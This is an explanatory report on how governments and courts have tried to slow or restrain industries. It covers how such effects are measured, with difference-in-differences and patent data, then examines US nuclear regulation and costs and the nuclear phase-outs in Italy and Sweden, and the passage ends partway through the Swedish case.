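# Attempts to Slow or Break Up an Industry: Nuclear Power, Semiconductors, Telecommunications and Steel

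## What slowing a technology means and how it is measured

Since 1900, governments and courts have repeatedly restricted technologies, or the firms that made them, by refusing licences, capping output, forcing companies to share their patents, splitting companies up and banning exports. The best-known cases come from nuclear power, telephones, electronics, steel and computer chips. These cases are relevant now because Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were calling for a slowdown in artificial intelligence. Whether the restrictions worked depends a good deal on what counts as holding back a technology or industry, and on how the effect is measured.

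### Five things a government can slow

A government can slow research, the development of products, the spread of those products among users, the growth of the industry that makes them, or the power of one firm within that industry. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Cloud seeding, the practice of treating clouds to bring on rain, is an example. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* puts American spending on cloud seeding research and development at about $100 million a year by 1974, adjusted for inflation. Then the public learned that the military had used the technique in the Vietnam War, and after a long outcry the government cut its funding, which was barely $1 million a year by 2000. Yet Zahar Koretsky, a doctoral researcher at Maastricht, found in preliminary results that the cut had little effect on small-scale seeding against drought.

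The five also affect one another. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. It concludes that limits on the use of a technology tend to hold back its development too, most clearly for nuclear power. They usually do this by keeping costs high. For many technologies, each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a unit by a roughly constant fraction. Suppose the fraction is 20 percent and the first units cost 100. After five doublings a unit costs 33, but if a rule stops the industry after two, it still costs 64 and fewer people buy it. The link is more direct for geoengineering, because opponents object to experiments on the grounds that nobody has shown the method to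 be safe, and nobody can show that without experiments.

Unlike the other interventions, reducing one firm's power may well speed the technology up. If a monopolist was keeping rivals from using an invention, weakening the monopolist lets them use it.

### Deliberate slowdowns and side effects

A deliberate slowdown is an action a government takes to make a technology advance or spread more slowly. Many other actions slow a technology unintentionally. Most antitrust cases (cases under the laws against monopolies and agreements that restrain competition) were meant to curb a firm's market power, not to slow the technology it sold. Meador, of the US Federal Trade Commission, similarly says that the core principles of competition law stay the same as markets evolve.

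Ordinary antitrust cases support this. *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai and colleagues, 2024) covers all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the US Department of Justice brought between 1971 and 2018. The most common charge was bid-rigging, in which rivals agree who will win a contract. After suits over past misconduct in local industries, such as waste collection, employment rose 5.4 percent and business formation rose 4.1 percent compared with the same industries in other states. The typical suit of this kind therefore made the industry bigger. This is better evidence about local industries like waste collection than about telephones. The Department also picks cases it thinks are serious and winnable, so doubling the number of suits might not double the benefit.

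Side effects can be large and welcome. The 1956 settlement between the government and the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, was supposed to open up the market for telephone equipment. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that it instead helped young and small companies in other industries, "arguably unintentionally so". Safety rules are harder to classify, because a regulator who requires thicker concrete to reduce accidents may or may not mind that reactors take longer to build.

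An accidental slowdown is decent evidence that a tool is strong enough to slow a technology, but much weaker evidence that a government could get the slowdown it wanted and sustain it once the affected firms fought back.

### The legal tools

An antitrust suit is a complaint in court that a firm has monopolised a market or agreed with others to restrain competition. In the United States, such suits rest on the Sherman Act of 1890. Many end without a verdict, in a consent decree, which is a settlement that the court makes binding. A decree or judgment may include compulsory licensing, which obliges a patent owner to let others use its inventions, free or for a set fee. It may also include divestiture, which obliges a company to give up part of its business. A breakup is a large divestiture. For example, in 1949 the government sued to separate the Bell telephone company from its manufacturer,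 Western Electric. The Department of Defense lobbied hard on Bell's behalf, and in 1956 the government settled for a consent decree with royalty-free licensing and no divestiture, as Watzinger and colleagues recount. Two other tools fall outside antitrust law. Safety licensing forbids anyone to build or operate something, such as a reactor, until a regulator approves it. Export controls ban the sale of certain goods, software or know-how to other countries, or require a licence for it. Governments openly use export controls to hold back other countries' technology.

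### The counterfactual

The effect of any of these tools is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Historians call what would have happened the counterfactual, and no one can observe it. An industry's growth or decline after a court order therefore doesn't by itself show the order's effect, because the industry might have declined anyway or grown faster without it.

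How much a single intervention could change depends partly on how technology advances in general, and scholars disagree about that. Matt Clancy, who reviews academic research on innovation, describes two views. In the first, there are a vast number of possible inventions and people explore them haphazardly. A few options gain an early lead by accident and then keep it, so a well-timed obstacle could permanently change an industry's direction. In the second, there are few useful options and inventors can reach them by many routes, so blocking one route mostly causes delay.

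Economists' standard method for estimating a counterfactual is difference-in-differences, which *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls arguably the most popular research design of its kind. It compares the change in a group affected by an action with the change in a similar, unaffected group over the same years. For example, suppose Country A and Country B both build power plants, but only Country A caps construction.

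| Plants built per year | Before the cap | After the cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (cap) | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Country B (no cap) | 60 | 90 | +30 |

After the cap, construction rose from 100 to 110 plants a year in Country A and from 60 to 90 in Country B. If A's construction would also have risen by 30 without the cap, A would have built 130 plants a year. The estimated effect of the cap is therefore (110 − 100) − (90 − 60) = −20 plants a year. Someone who looked only at Country A would conclude that the cap had failed, because construction there rose.

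The arithmetic is simple, but the assumptions behind it are hard to satisfy. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets them out. The main one is parallel trends: without the action, the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average. They may start at different levels, as A and B do, but they must not have a separate reason to diverge. They often do have one, because governments tend to step in when an industry is booming or has just had an accident. Researchers often check whether the groups moved together beforehand, but Roth and colleagues warn that this check often lacks the statistical power to detect a difference, so passing it is only weak evidence for parallel trends.

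The estimated effect can also depend on whether change is measured in absolute or proportional terms. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that trends that are parallel in absolute numbers are typically not parallel as ratios. Country B's construction grew by half. If Country A's had done the same without the cap, it would have reached 150, and the estimated effect of the cap would be −40 rather than the −20 found by comparing absolute changes. The table alone doesn't show which estimate is right.

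The method also assumes that builders did not change their plans in anticipation of the cap. Suppose builders in A expected the cap and rushed to build before it, and would otherwise have built 90 plants in the first period. Then the counterfactual is 120 plants and the true effect is −10 plants.

Finally, it assumes no spillover, meaning that what happens to one group does not affect the other. Suppose ten of B's 90 plants exist only because builders left A. Without the cap, B would have gone from 60 to 80 plants and A from 100 to 120, so the true effect on A is again −10. The world as a whole has lost no plants, because B gained the ten that A lost. This could happen whenever one country restrains an industry that others are free to pursue.

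Spillovers can also hide an effect. Babina and colleagues note that firms in other states may behave better after reading about a lawsuit, which would make the estimated benefit too small. They studied only local industries, partly to limit this problem, and they draw no conclusions about nationally dominant firms because they see no credible control group for them. Most of the famous cases involve such firms, including the Bell System, or whole countries. One way around this is to compare something smaller than the firm. In the published version of their Bell study, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) matched individual Bell patents with similar patents from other owners. This provides a control group for inventions, but it cannot show what Bell would have become without restrictions.

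### Patents, costs, output and dates

Even with a perfect control group, researchers need a way to measure innovation. They favour patents, which cover a huge range of technologies and go back centuries. Later patents also cite earlier ones, and these citations give a rough measure of follow-on innovation, the later inventions that build on an earlier one. But patents are a biased sample of inventions. Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, concludes that fewer than half of inventions get a patent, and many patents are worth little. Owners abandoned almost 60 percent of the American patents granted in 1994 before the end of their term. Large firms also value patents more than small ones do. In one survey that Clancy cites, 69 percent of firms with over $1 billion in sales rated patents as somewhat or very important, against 24 percent of firms with under $10 million.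 Splitting a large firm into small ones could therefore lower the number of patents without anyone inventing less, which makes patents an awkward measure for studying breakups.

Patent counts sometimes change for reasons unrelated to invention. Patents granted in the United States fell in the 1970s, but the Patent Office was short of money, according to Griliches (1990) in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, so the fall is not good evidence of a slowdown in technology. Clancy still trusts careful work with patents because he found that studies with and without them basically agreed on about 85 percent of the questions he had reviewed. That trust seems fair for comparisons within one field over a few years, but much less so for raw national totals.

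Changes in cost show whether a technology is becoming easier to afford, which often determines how widely it spreads, but they don't show why the cost changed. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety regulation. That costs rose tenfold and that regulation caused the rise are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Output, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of chips, is the natural measure of an industry's growth, but it is a poor measure of research. Revenue can fail to show growth in output if prices fall. In the industries that Babina and colleagues studied, sales hardly changed while employment rose, and they infer that firms were producing more and charging less.

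Adoption dates show when a technology reached its users and make countries easy to compare, but they don't show whether the technology was ready sooner or who delayed it. For example, scientists ran the first challenge trial for a covid vaccine only after several vaccines had been approved by the ordinary route. AI Impacts attributes the delay to ethical norms and the review boards that enforce them, but also doubts that manufacturers would have gained much from going faster. The trial's date is consistent with both explanations.

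### Collections of restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas defines technological restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. In online comments about his search for precedents, Maas counted about 160 candidate cases of restraint, delay or abandonment, many of which still needed analysis. In the same comments, he distinguished restraint that an actor chooses alone, restraint that several actors coordinate, and restraint that outsiders impose.

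The list is mixed. It includes the Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms in Japan and the American, British and Soviet decisions to give up radiological weapons. It also includes English sawmills, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and the flying shuttle, which reached weaving only in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. The shuttle's delay involved no restraint. In other cases, the cause is disputed. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to the more masculine image of petrol cars and the appeal of touring, but an engineer would probably cite the battery first.

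AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This excludes technologies that were merely unprofitable and those whose feared harms would have fallen only on the actor. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials) and a longer set of plausible cases that nobody had yet examined, from airships to fracking. Even the three investigated cases may not meet the requirement that the actor could expect to capture substantial value. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to society, but it is unclear who could capture that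 value, and AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to question whether its cases show that actors resisted strong temptation.

Both collections have a deeper problem, which is that they were compiled by looking for technologies that people held back and so leave out the attempts that failed. AI Impacts, for example, found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature for examples of resistance. Such a list can't be used to work out how often restraint succeeds. Even if all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine successes, the success rate would be 80 percent with 40 failed attempts and 9 percent with 1,600. Nor can the list be used to identify which conditions make restraint succeed, since public outrage, for instance, may have been just as common among the failures.

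Maas worries about the opposite bias. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* suggests that the survey may be a low estimate, because weapons that were never built get less attention than those that were. That may well be right, but a longer list of successes still wouldn't show how many attempts failed. A better sample would include every order, cap or breakup, regardless of outcome. The well-known cases in nuclear power, telephones, electronics, steel and chips come closer to this because they include industries that kept growing under restriction. They are still not a random sample, since people rarely write books about court orders that changed nothing.

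To assess each case, we need to know what the authorities wanted, including whether they meant to slow the technology at all; which tool they used; and what then happened to research, products, the technology's spread, the industry and the firm. It is harder to determine how much of this the action caused, since recessions, wars and rival inventions tend to occur in the same years. We also need to know what other countries did in the meantime, because a technology that one country holds back may move to another. Finally, we need to know how long the restriction lasted and whether the industry caught up once it ended.

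## Nuclear power in the United States: regulation and rising costs

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that then oversaw nuclear power, forecast that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay that treats the case as a precedent for stopping AI. Some European countries banned new reactors. Congress never did, but American utilities stopped ordering them. Safety regulation added a lot to the cost of reactors, and this is the popular explanation for the decline. But orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity was also weakening and borrowing was becoming more expensive, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these causes.

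### From promotion to cancellation

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to own reactors. The Commission then had to both encourage utilities to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe. The first full-scale American plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse attracted customers by selling complete plants at a fixed price, and lost money on them. Later buyers bore the risk of cost overruns themselves but kept ordering. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that after the oil crisis of 1973, the Nixon administration's plan for energy independence called for 1,000 plants by 2000. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973.

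Nuclear power faced opposition almost from the start. In the early 1960s local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) notes that these organisations never defeated nuclear power outright in national politics. They had more success in hearings and in court.

Opponents' biggest court victory concerned a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approved. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's rules, its licensing boards did not have to consider those effects unless someone raised them at a hearing. In July 1971 a federal appeals court rejected this approach. The Commission had to weigh the environmental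 effects of each plant itself, including plants already under construction, and it held up licences for months while it rewrote its procedures. Both Calvert Cliffs reactors still opened in the 1970s and are running today.

Radiation rules also tightened in the 1970s. Regulators already set a maximum dose for workers and neighbours, and they added a duty to keep doses below that maximum "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* traces the principle to concerns that any dose, however small, might harm health. With only a dose limit, engineers could stop adding shielding once they met it, but ALARA requires them to continue until more would be unreasonable, a point that can be disputed at length.

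Critics argued that the Atomic Energy Commission should not both promote and regulate reactors. Congress agreed and abolished it. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and a separate agency took over research. The split removed a conflict of interest but created a different problem, because the NRC would be blamed for an accident but got little credit for a plant that ran well. Many critics of the NRC think this explains the "regulatory ratchet", the tendency of safety rules to tighten and rarely loosen.

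The boom in reactor orders was over by 1975. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, counted 28 reactor orders in 1974, four in 1975 and none after 1978. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Construction permits, which come later than orders, peaked at 23 in 1974.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. Nearby residents received an average dose smaller than two days of natural background radiation, but public opinion turned sharply against nuclear power. The NRC issued no more permits to build new plants until 2012. Utilities had 94 reactors under construction when the accident happened. They finished 52 and cancelled 42, by Poberejsky and Gex's count.

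### How a rule raises the cost of a reactor

After a worker's candle started a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, American regulators broadly required a reactor's main and backup control cables to run along separate routes. Such a rule adds some cable and a few walls to a plant that is still being designed, but it can require redoing a good part of a half-built one.

The engineers have to redraw the cable routes and recheck everything nearby, since a wall that now carries cable trays may need to withstand a stronger earthquake. Some crews tear out finished work and redo it, while others wait on full pay for the new drawings. Inspectors have to approve the result. The owner keeps paying for supervisors, cranes and security, as well as interest on the money already borrowed. If regulators issue another rule in the meantime, some of the work starts over. Utilities had made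 themselves vulnerable to this because they often began pouring concrete long before the engineers had finished the design.

AI Impacts considers these changes during construction especially damaging. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

The interest is easy to underestimate. Take a reactor that would cost $10 billion if the owner could build it overnight. (Engineers do call this the overnight cost. It leaves out interest during construction.) The owner spends the money in equal instalments at the end of each year and pays 7 percent interest. If construction takes *n* years, the bill on completion is

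(10/*n*) × (1.07ⁿ − 1) / 0.07

billion dollars. A seven-year build comes to $12.4 billion, of which $2.4 billion is interest. If a four-year delay spreads the same work over eleven years, the bill is $14.3 billion. But suppose instead that the owner finishes in seven years and then waits four more for permission to switch the reactor on. The whole $12.4 billion now gathers interest, and the bill reaches $16.2 billion.

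| Total bill, in billions of dollars | 7% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Built in seven years | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| Same work spread over eleven years | 14.3 | 18.8 |
| Built in seven years, then idle for four | 16.2 | 22.7 |

In this example, a four-year delay adds between $2 billion and $8 billion, depending on when it occurs and the owner's cost of capital. The example leaves out inflation, extra labour and lost electricity sales, and assumes that nothing had to be rebuilt. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island was a real case of an idle plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each plant, and local officials refused to take part in one for Shoreham. Its owner gave up the reactor in 1989, after spending about $6 billion, without ever running it commercially.

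ALARA may also raise costs by cancelling out savings. Jack Devanney, an engineer whose book on nuclear power's failure AI Impacts draws on, argues that the principle prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap. If reactors can undercut coal, their owners can afford more protection, so more protection is "reasonable", and the advantage disappears. He is probably partly right about the incentives, but it is hard to find evidence that the cost is large. When the NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop ALARA and loosen several related rules, it estimated that industry would save about $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the 93 or so operating reactors, and none to the hospitals and laboratories that follow the same rules, each reactor would save only about $100,000 a year. The estimate mostly concerns existing facilities, so it would leave out the cost of thick walls and complicated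 layouts that ALARA encouraged decades ago. Still, Devanney's argument alone is not enough to show that ALARA caused much of the ninefold rise.

### What the cost studies found

In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants* (2007), Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman estimated the cost of electricity from 99 American reactors as it left the plant, including construction, interest, fuel and upkeep. Electricity from the most expensive reactors cost several times as much as that from the cheapest. Later plants faced stricter rules, which explains some of the gap. But the plants shared a regulator and mostly used the same basic technology, so such a wide gap suggests that who built a plant also mattered a good deal.

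In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs per unit of capacity roughly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, even among plants finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

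The journal *Energy Policy* published two critical replies in 2017. Koomey, Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that overnight costs exclude interest and so hide most of the damage done by delay. They also said that including small early prototypes made the long-run trend look better than it was, and that nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures. Alexander Gilbert, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues likewise argued that a study of overnight costs understates overruns and financial risk. Lovering and her co-authors answered that interest rates differ so much between countries and decades that including them would make construction itself harder to compare.

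Overnight cost is more useful for judging whether builders needed more concrete and labour, while total cost helps explain why utilities stopped buying reactors, because it includes the interest they had to pay. American costs rose steeply by both measures. The objection about the South Korean data is more serious, since South Korea is the main evidence that costs can fall.

Unlike those two studies, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) separated American reactor costs by type, covering five decades, and modelled what drove each part. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering and the supervision of labour, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell meant to hold radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017,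 only partly because of safety rules. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first, the reverse of the usual pattern in manufacturing.

The study shows that stricter rules did not raise costs mainly by requiring more steel and concrete. Many readers have taken this as a verdict against the regulatory explanation, which goes too far, because new safety rules partly add soft costs, such as the time spent redrawing plans and supervising idle crews. The study can't show how many of the extra engineers and supervisors were there because of the NRC and how many because the builder was disorganised.

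### Demand, interest and management

Even if regulations had stayed as they were in 1965, utilities would have bought far fewer reactors after 1973 than they had planned. American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for decades, but it grew by only 2 to 3 percent a year in the years after the oil crisis. A utility with 10 gigawatts of plants in 1973 that expected 7 percent growth would need 19.7 gigawatts ten years later, so it would order about ten large reactors. If demand grew by 2.5 percent instead, it would need only 12.8 gigawatts, and about seven of those reactors would have no customers. This risk is especially high for plants that take a decade to build, because the owner has to predict demand so far ahead.

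Interest rates also rose, so a delay that would have been minor in 1965 could ruin a utility in 1981. In late 1980, banks were charging their best business customers around 20 percent. High rates and long delays multiply each other's effect: in the table above, the same four idle years cost $3.8 billion at 7 percent and $8.3 billion at 12 percent. It therefore makes little sense to split the overrun into separate percentages for regulation and interest.

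Some utilities were also bad at building reactors. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five at once, on three sites, with three different designs, though no regulator required it to use three. It finished one and defaulted on its bonds. Poberejsky and Gex take this as a sign of an immature industry that tried to expand too fast. They note that American reactors of the period produced only about 60 percent of their potential output, compared with 90 percent by 2000.

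Three Mile Island cannot have been the original cause, because orders had collapsed four years before the accident. According to a 2013 article by Hultman and Koomey, 40 percent of reactor cancellations also came before it. Poberejsky and Gex respond that the later cancellations were different, because many more of them came in mid-construction. Utilities had abandoned only three partly built reactors before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a partly built plant is a much bigger decision than cancelling an order, so this is decent evidence that the accident, or the regulatory response to it, did additional harm. But the country also had a recession and record interest rates in those years, and most of the 32 had been in trouble for some time.

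Regulation was tightening well before 1979 and may have contributed to rising costs. Slow growth in demand explains why utilities cancelled orders, but not why American reactors cost several times as much as South Korean ones.

Demand and interest rates probably account for most of the collapse in orders. Regulation and poor management better explain why so few utilities ordered reactors again when conditions improved.

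It is also doubtful that the slowdown was deliberate. The court in the Calvert Cliffs case was enforcing an environmental law, and Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission to remove a conflict of interest. AI Impacts is unsure whether the NRC lacked any incentive to let plants get built, or whether anti-nuclear activists pursued tighter rules as a strategy. Both could be true, since activists can exploit a process that its designers never meant as an obstacle.

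### Did Three Mile Island stop research as well?

Poberejsky and Gex tried to measure how the accident affected patents and the number and size of reactors. They used synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences. They compared the United States with a weighted average of several other countries, choosing the weights so that the average's reactor count matched the American one as closely as possible before 1979. The difference between the two after the accident is the estimated effect.

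| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 |

By this estimate, the United States would have had almost 200 more reactors without the accident. That figure is much less certain than it appears. Although the two lines meet around 1980, the synthetic United States added 67 reactors during the 1970s and the real one only 41, so some of the later gap would have opened up without any accident. Poberejsky and Gex also left out Belgium, Spain and Sweden because those countries had restricted reactors themselves. That is reasonable for a control group without restrictions, but it leaves a comparison with countries that kept building, such as France and Japan, which had much less coal than the United States.

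The patent results are weaker still. Poberejsky and Gex looked at patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources", which fell from about 250 a year before the accident to around 30 in 1980. They found 156 American patents by 2020, compared with 495 in a synthetic version built from other nuclear physics patents. The missing patents would have been worth about $3 billion. But the category they studied mostly covers inventions such as batteries powered by radioactive isotopes. Reactors and power plants have separate categories, and neither shows a comparable break. Such a steep fall within a year of the accident also looks suspiciously fast, because patents usually take a couple of years to go from application to grant. The fall happened in many countries at once. The control group also includes patents on radiation protection, which nearly tripled around the time of the accident and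 so may make the shortfall look bigger.

The third result is that the capacity of new reactors around the world, which had been growing by about 10 percent a year, stopped growing around 1980. Poberejsky and Gex suggest that without the accident reactors would now be about three times as powerful. They extrapolate this from the correlation between patents and capacity, but concede that the causal effect of patents on capacity is beyond the scope of their paper. Another possible explanation is that a grid must be able to cope when its largest plant suddenly shuts down, and a three-gigawatt reactor makes that difficult. The paper's most dramatic figures, including 2.3 million avoidable deaths, depend on all of these steps.

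Spending is better evidence that research slowed. American public spending on nuclear research fell from nearly $6 billion in 1979 to about $0.5 billion by the late 1990s, in 2022 prices. The number of doctorates in nuclear physics and engineering held steady, so the field had not run out of scientists. The accident was only one cause of the cut. Much of it fell on breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. President Carter had turned against them in 1977 because they produce plutonium usable in weapons.

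AI Impacts also sees a sign of stagnation in the use of pre-1970 designs by countries still building reactors. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, follows one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. However, the Atomic Energy Commission cut off support for molten salt reactors in the 1970s because it preferred breeders, a choice between research programmes that had little to do with safety regulation.

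### What the country gave up

AI Impacts estimates that expensive reactors directly cost the United States about $16 billion a year. It starts from a price of $150 per megawatt-hour for new American nuclear power, of which construction is about 80 percent, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter as much. At South Korean prices, construction would come to $30 and the total to $60, which AI Impacts takes to be about $20 less than coal. The United States generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. Moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $20 on each of 800 million megawatt-hours, or $16 billion, which is about 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity.

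The indirect costs are larger. Replacing that much coal would prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution and $30 billion in climate damage each year.

These figures depend heavily on what the reactors replace. If they replace natural gas, the direct saving is close to nothing and the deaths avoided fall to about 2,000 a year. Coal's share of American electricity had already dropped from 45 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2022, so replacing a fifth of the supply now would eliminate all coal power. The estimate fits 1990 better than today. It also assumes that better regulation alone would bring prices down to South Korean levels, which the evidence on management and labour makes doubtful. The $16 billion is better read as the value of building reactors as cheaply as South Korea does, by whatever means, than as the cost of NRC regulation.

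### The attempted reversal

The federal government is now trying to reverse the tightening of nuclear regulation. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, including Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order's goal is to increase nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. That would take roughly eleven new large reactors a year, the average rate at which regulators issued construction permits during the boom.

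The executive order set a deadline of November 23, 2026, for the overhaul of NRC rules, which aims to have new reactors approved within 18 months. In March, NRC officials said they were on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September, the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to run "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

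Several changes are already final. The new Part 53 rules can be used for any type of reactor, so companies with unusual designs no longer have to seek exemptions from requirements written for water-cooled ones, according to the NRC. The NRC says another rule lets applicants reuse the safety case from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorised. Under a third rule, most contested hearings should take about a year instead of the several years they often took, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the NRC also narrowed the role of its independent safety committee to new designs and significant safety questions.

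The proposal to drop ALARA is more controversial. The NRC announced it on July 1, 2026, and took comments until the end of August. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC expected in July to issue a final rule within months, and that the Energy Department had already abandoned the principle. The maximum doses would mostly stay the same. Below them, facilities would take specified precautions that get stricter as doses approach the limit. They could decline further measures because of cost, and the American Institute of Physics reports an example threshold of $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person, and the main annual limit for a worker is five rem. At that threshold, a facility could decline to install shielding that would spare a crew ten person-rem if it cost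 more than $52,000.

ALARA rests on the assumption that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. The NRC refused petitions to abandon that assumption as recently as 2021. It now argues against ALARA mainly on practical grounds: the rule has no clear stopping point, inspectors can enforce it inconsistently, and companies often spend far more on reducing doses than the NRC's own guidance recommends. But companies that already do more than they must may well continue to do so. Current licence holders could keep their existing programmes, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

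Congress is also considering a broader bill, meant to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026 (Chastain, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*). Two days later it still needed to pass the House, where some Democrats feared that Trump would use it to favour fossil fuels (Whalen, 2026, *Senate passes bill overhauling permitting*). *Senate clears permitting reform after a bitter split among greens* (Boudreau, 2026) lists solar farms, transmission lines and gas pipelines among the projects the bill could speed up. If new pipelines made gas cheaper, reactors would be harder to sell.

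Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only American power reactors started since 1978 that have been finished. Construction began in 2013, and the reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion. Their owners had a licence to build and operate them before construction began, so slow approval can't explain much of the delay. A year saved before construction is also worth far less than a year saved near the end, when the owner is paying interest on nearly all the money it will borrow. Faster licensing should still encourage more companies to apply. In June 2026 Nieh said that advanced reactors could be generating power by 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *Small nuclear reactors could be operational by 2030, chief regulator says*.

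## Nuclear power closed by law: Germany, Italy and Sweden

Voters and parliaments in Sweden, Italy and Germany set out to end the use of nuclear power, whereas American regulators made reactors expensive without clearly meaning to stop them. Italy closed its last reactors within three years of its first vote, and Germany closed its last three in April 2023. Sweden closed two of its twelve reactors by political order and still runs six. By late 2026 Italy and Sweden had changed their laws to allow new reactors, while the German ban was still in force. The bans had a large effect in Italy and Germany, but it is hard to find much effect on reactor construction elsewhere.

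### Italy votes twice

Italian voters can repeal laws by referendum but can't write new ones. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, campaigners therefore put three narrow questions on the ballot in November 1987: whether the state should keep its power to overrule towns that refused a power station, whether it should keep paying towns that accepted one, and whether ENEL, the state electricity company, should be free to join nuclear projects abroad. None of the repeals would have closed a reactor. But the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent of the vote on each, by AI Impacts' account, and the government took this as a verdict on nuclear power in general. By 1990 it had shut all four of Italy's plants, one of which had been idle for years, and abandoned another that was partly built. This caused fairly little disruption, because reactors had supplied less than 5 percent of the country's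 electricity.

Silvio Berlusconi's government, elected in 2008, called the decision a terrible mistake that had cost Italy more than €50 billion. That would be about €2.4 billion a year, but the estimate deserves little weight because it comes from politicians who were trying to win support for new reactors. Their plan went to a referendum in June 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, and 94 percent of voters rejected it. That figure somewhat overstates the opposition, because an Italian referendum counts only if more than half the electorate votes, which gave supporters of nuclear power a reason to stay at home. Turnout was about 55 percent, so roughly 52 percent of eligible Italians voted against the plan.

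Italy continued to use nuclear electricity, becoming one of Europe's largest consumers of power from its neighbours' reactors, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

### Sweden votes to leave and keeps building

Sweden held its referendum in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would have phased out nuclear power. The winning option, with 39.1 percent of the vote, was to complete the twelve reactors that Sweden had built or planned, then retire them as jobs and the need for electricity allowed. It also included more public ownership of power plants. A similar option without public ownership got 18.9 percent. The strictest option, which would have stopped new reactors and closed the existing ones within ten years, got 38.7 percent.

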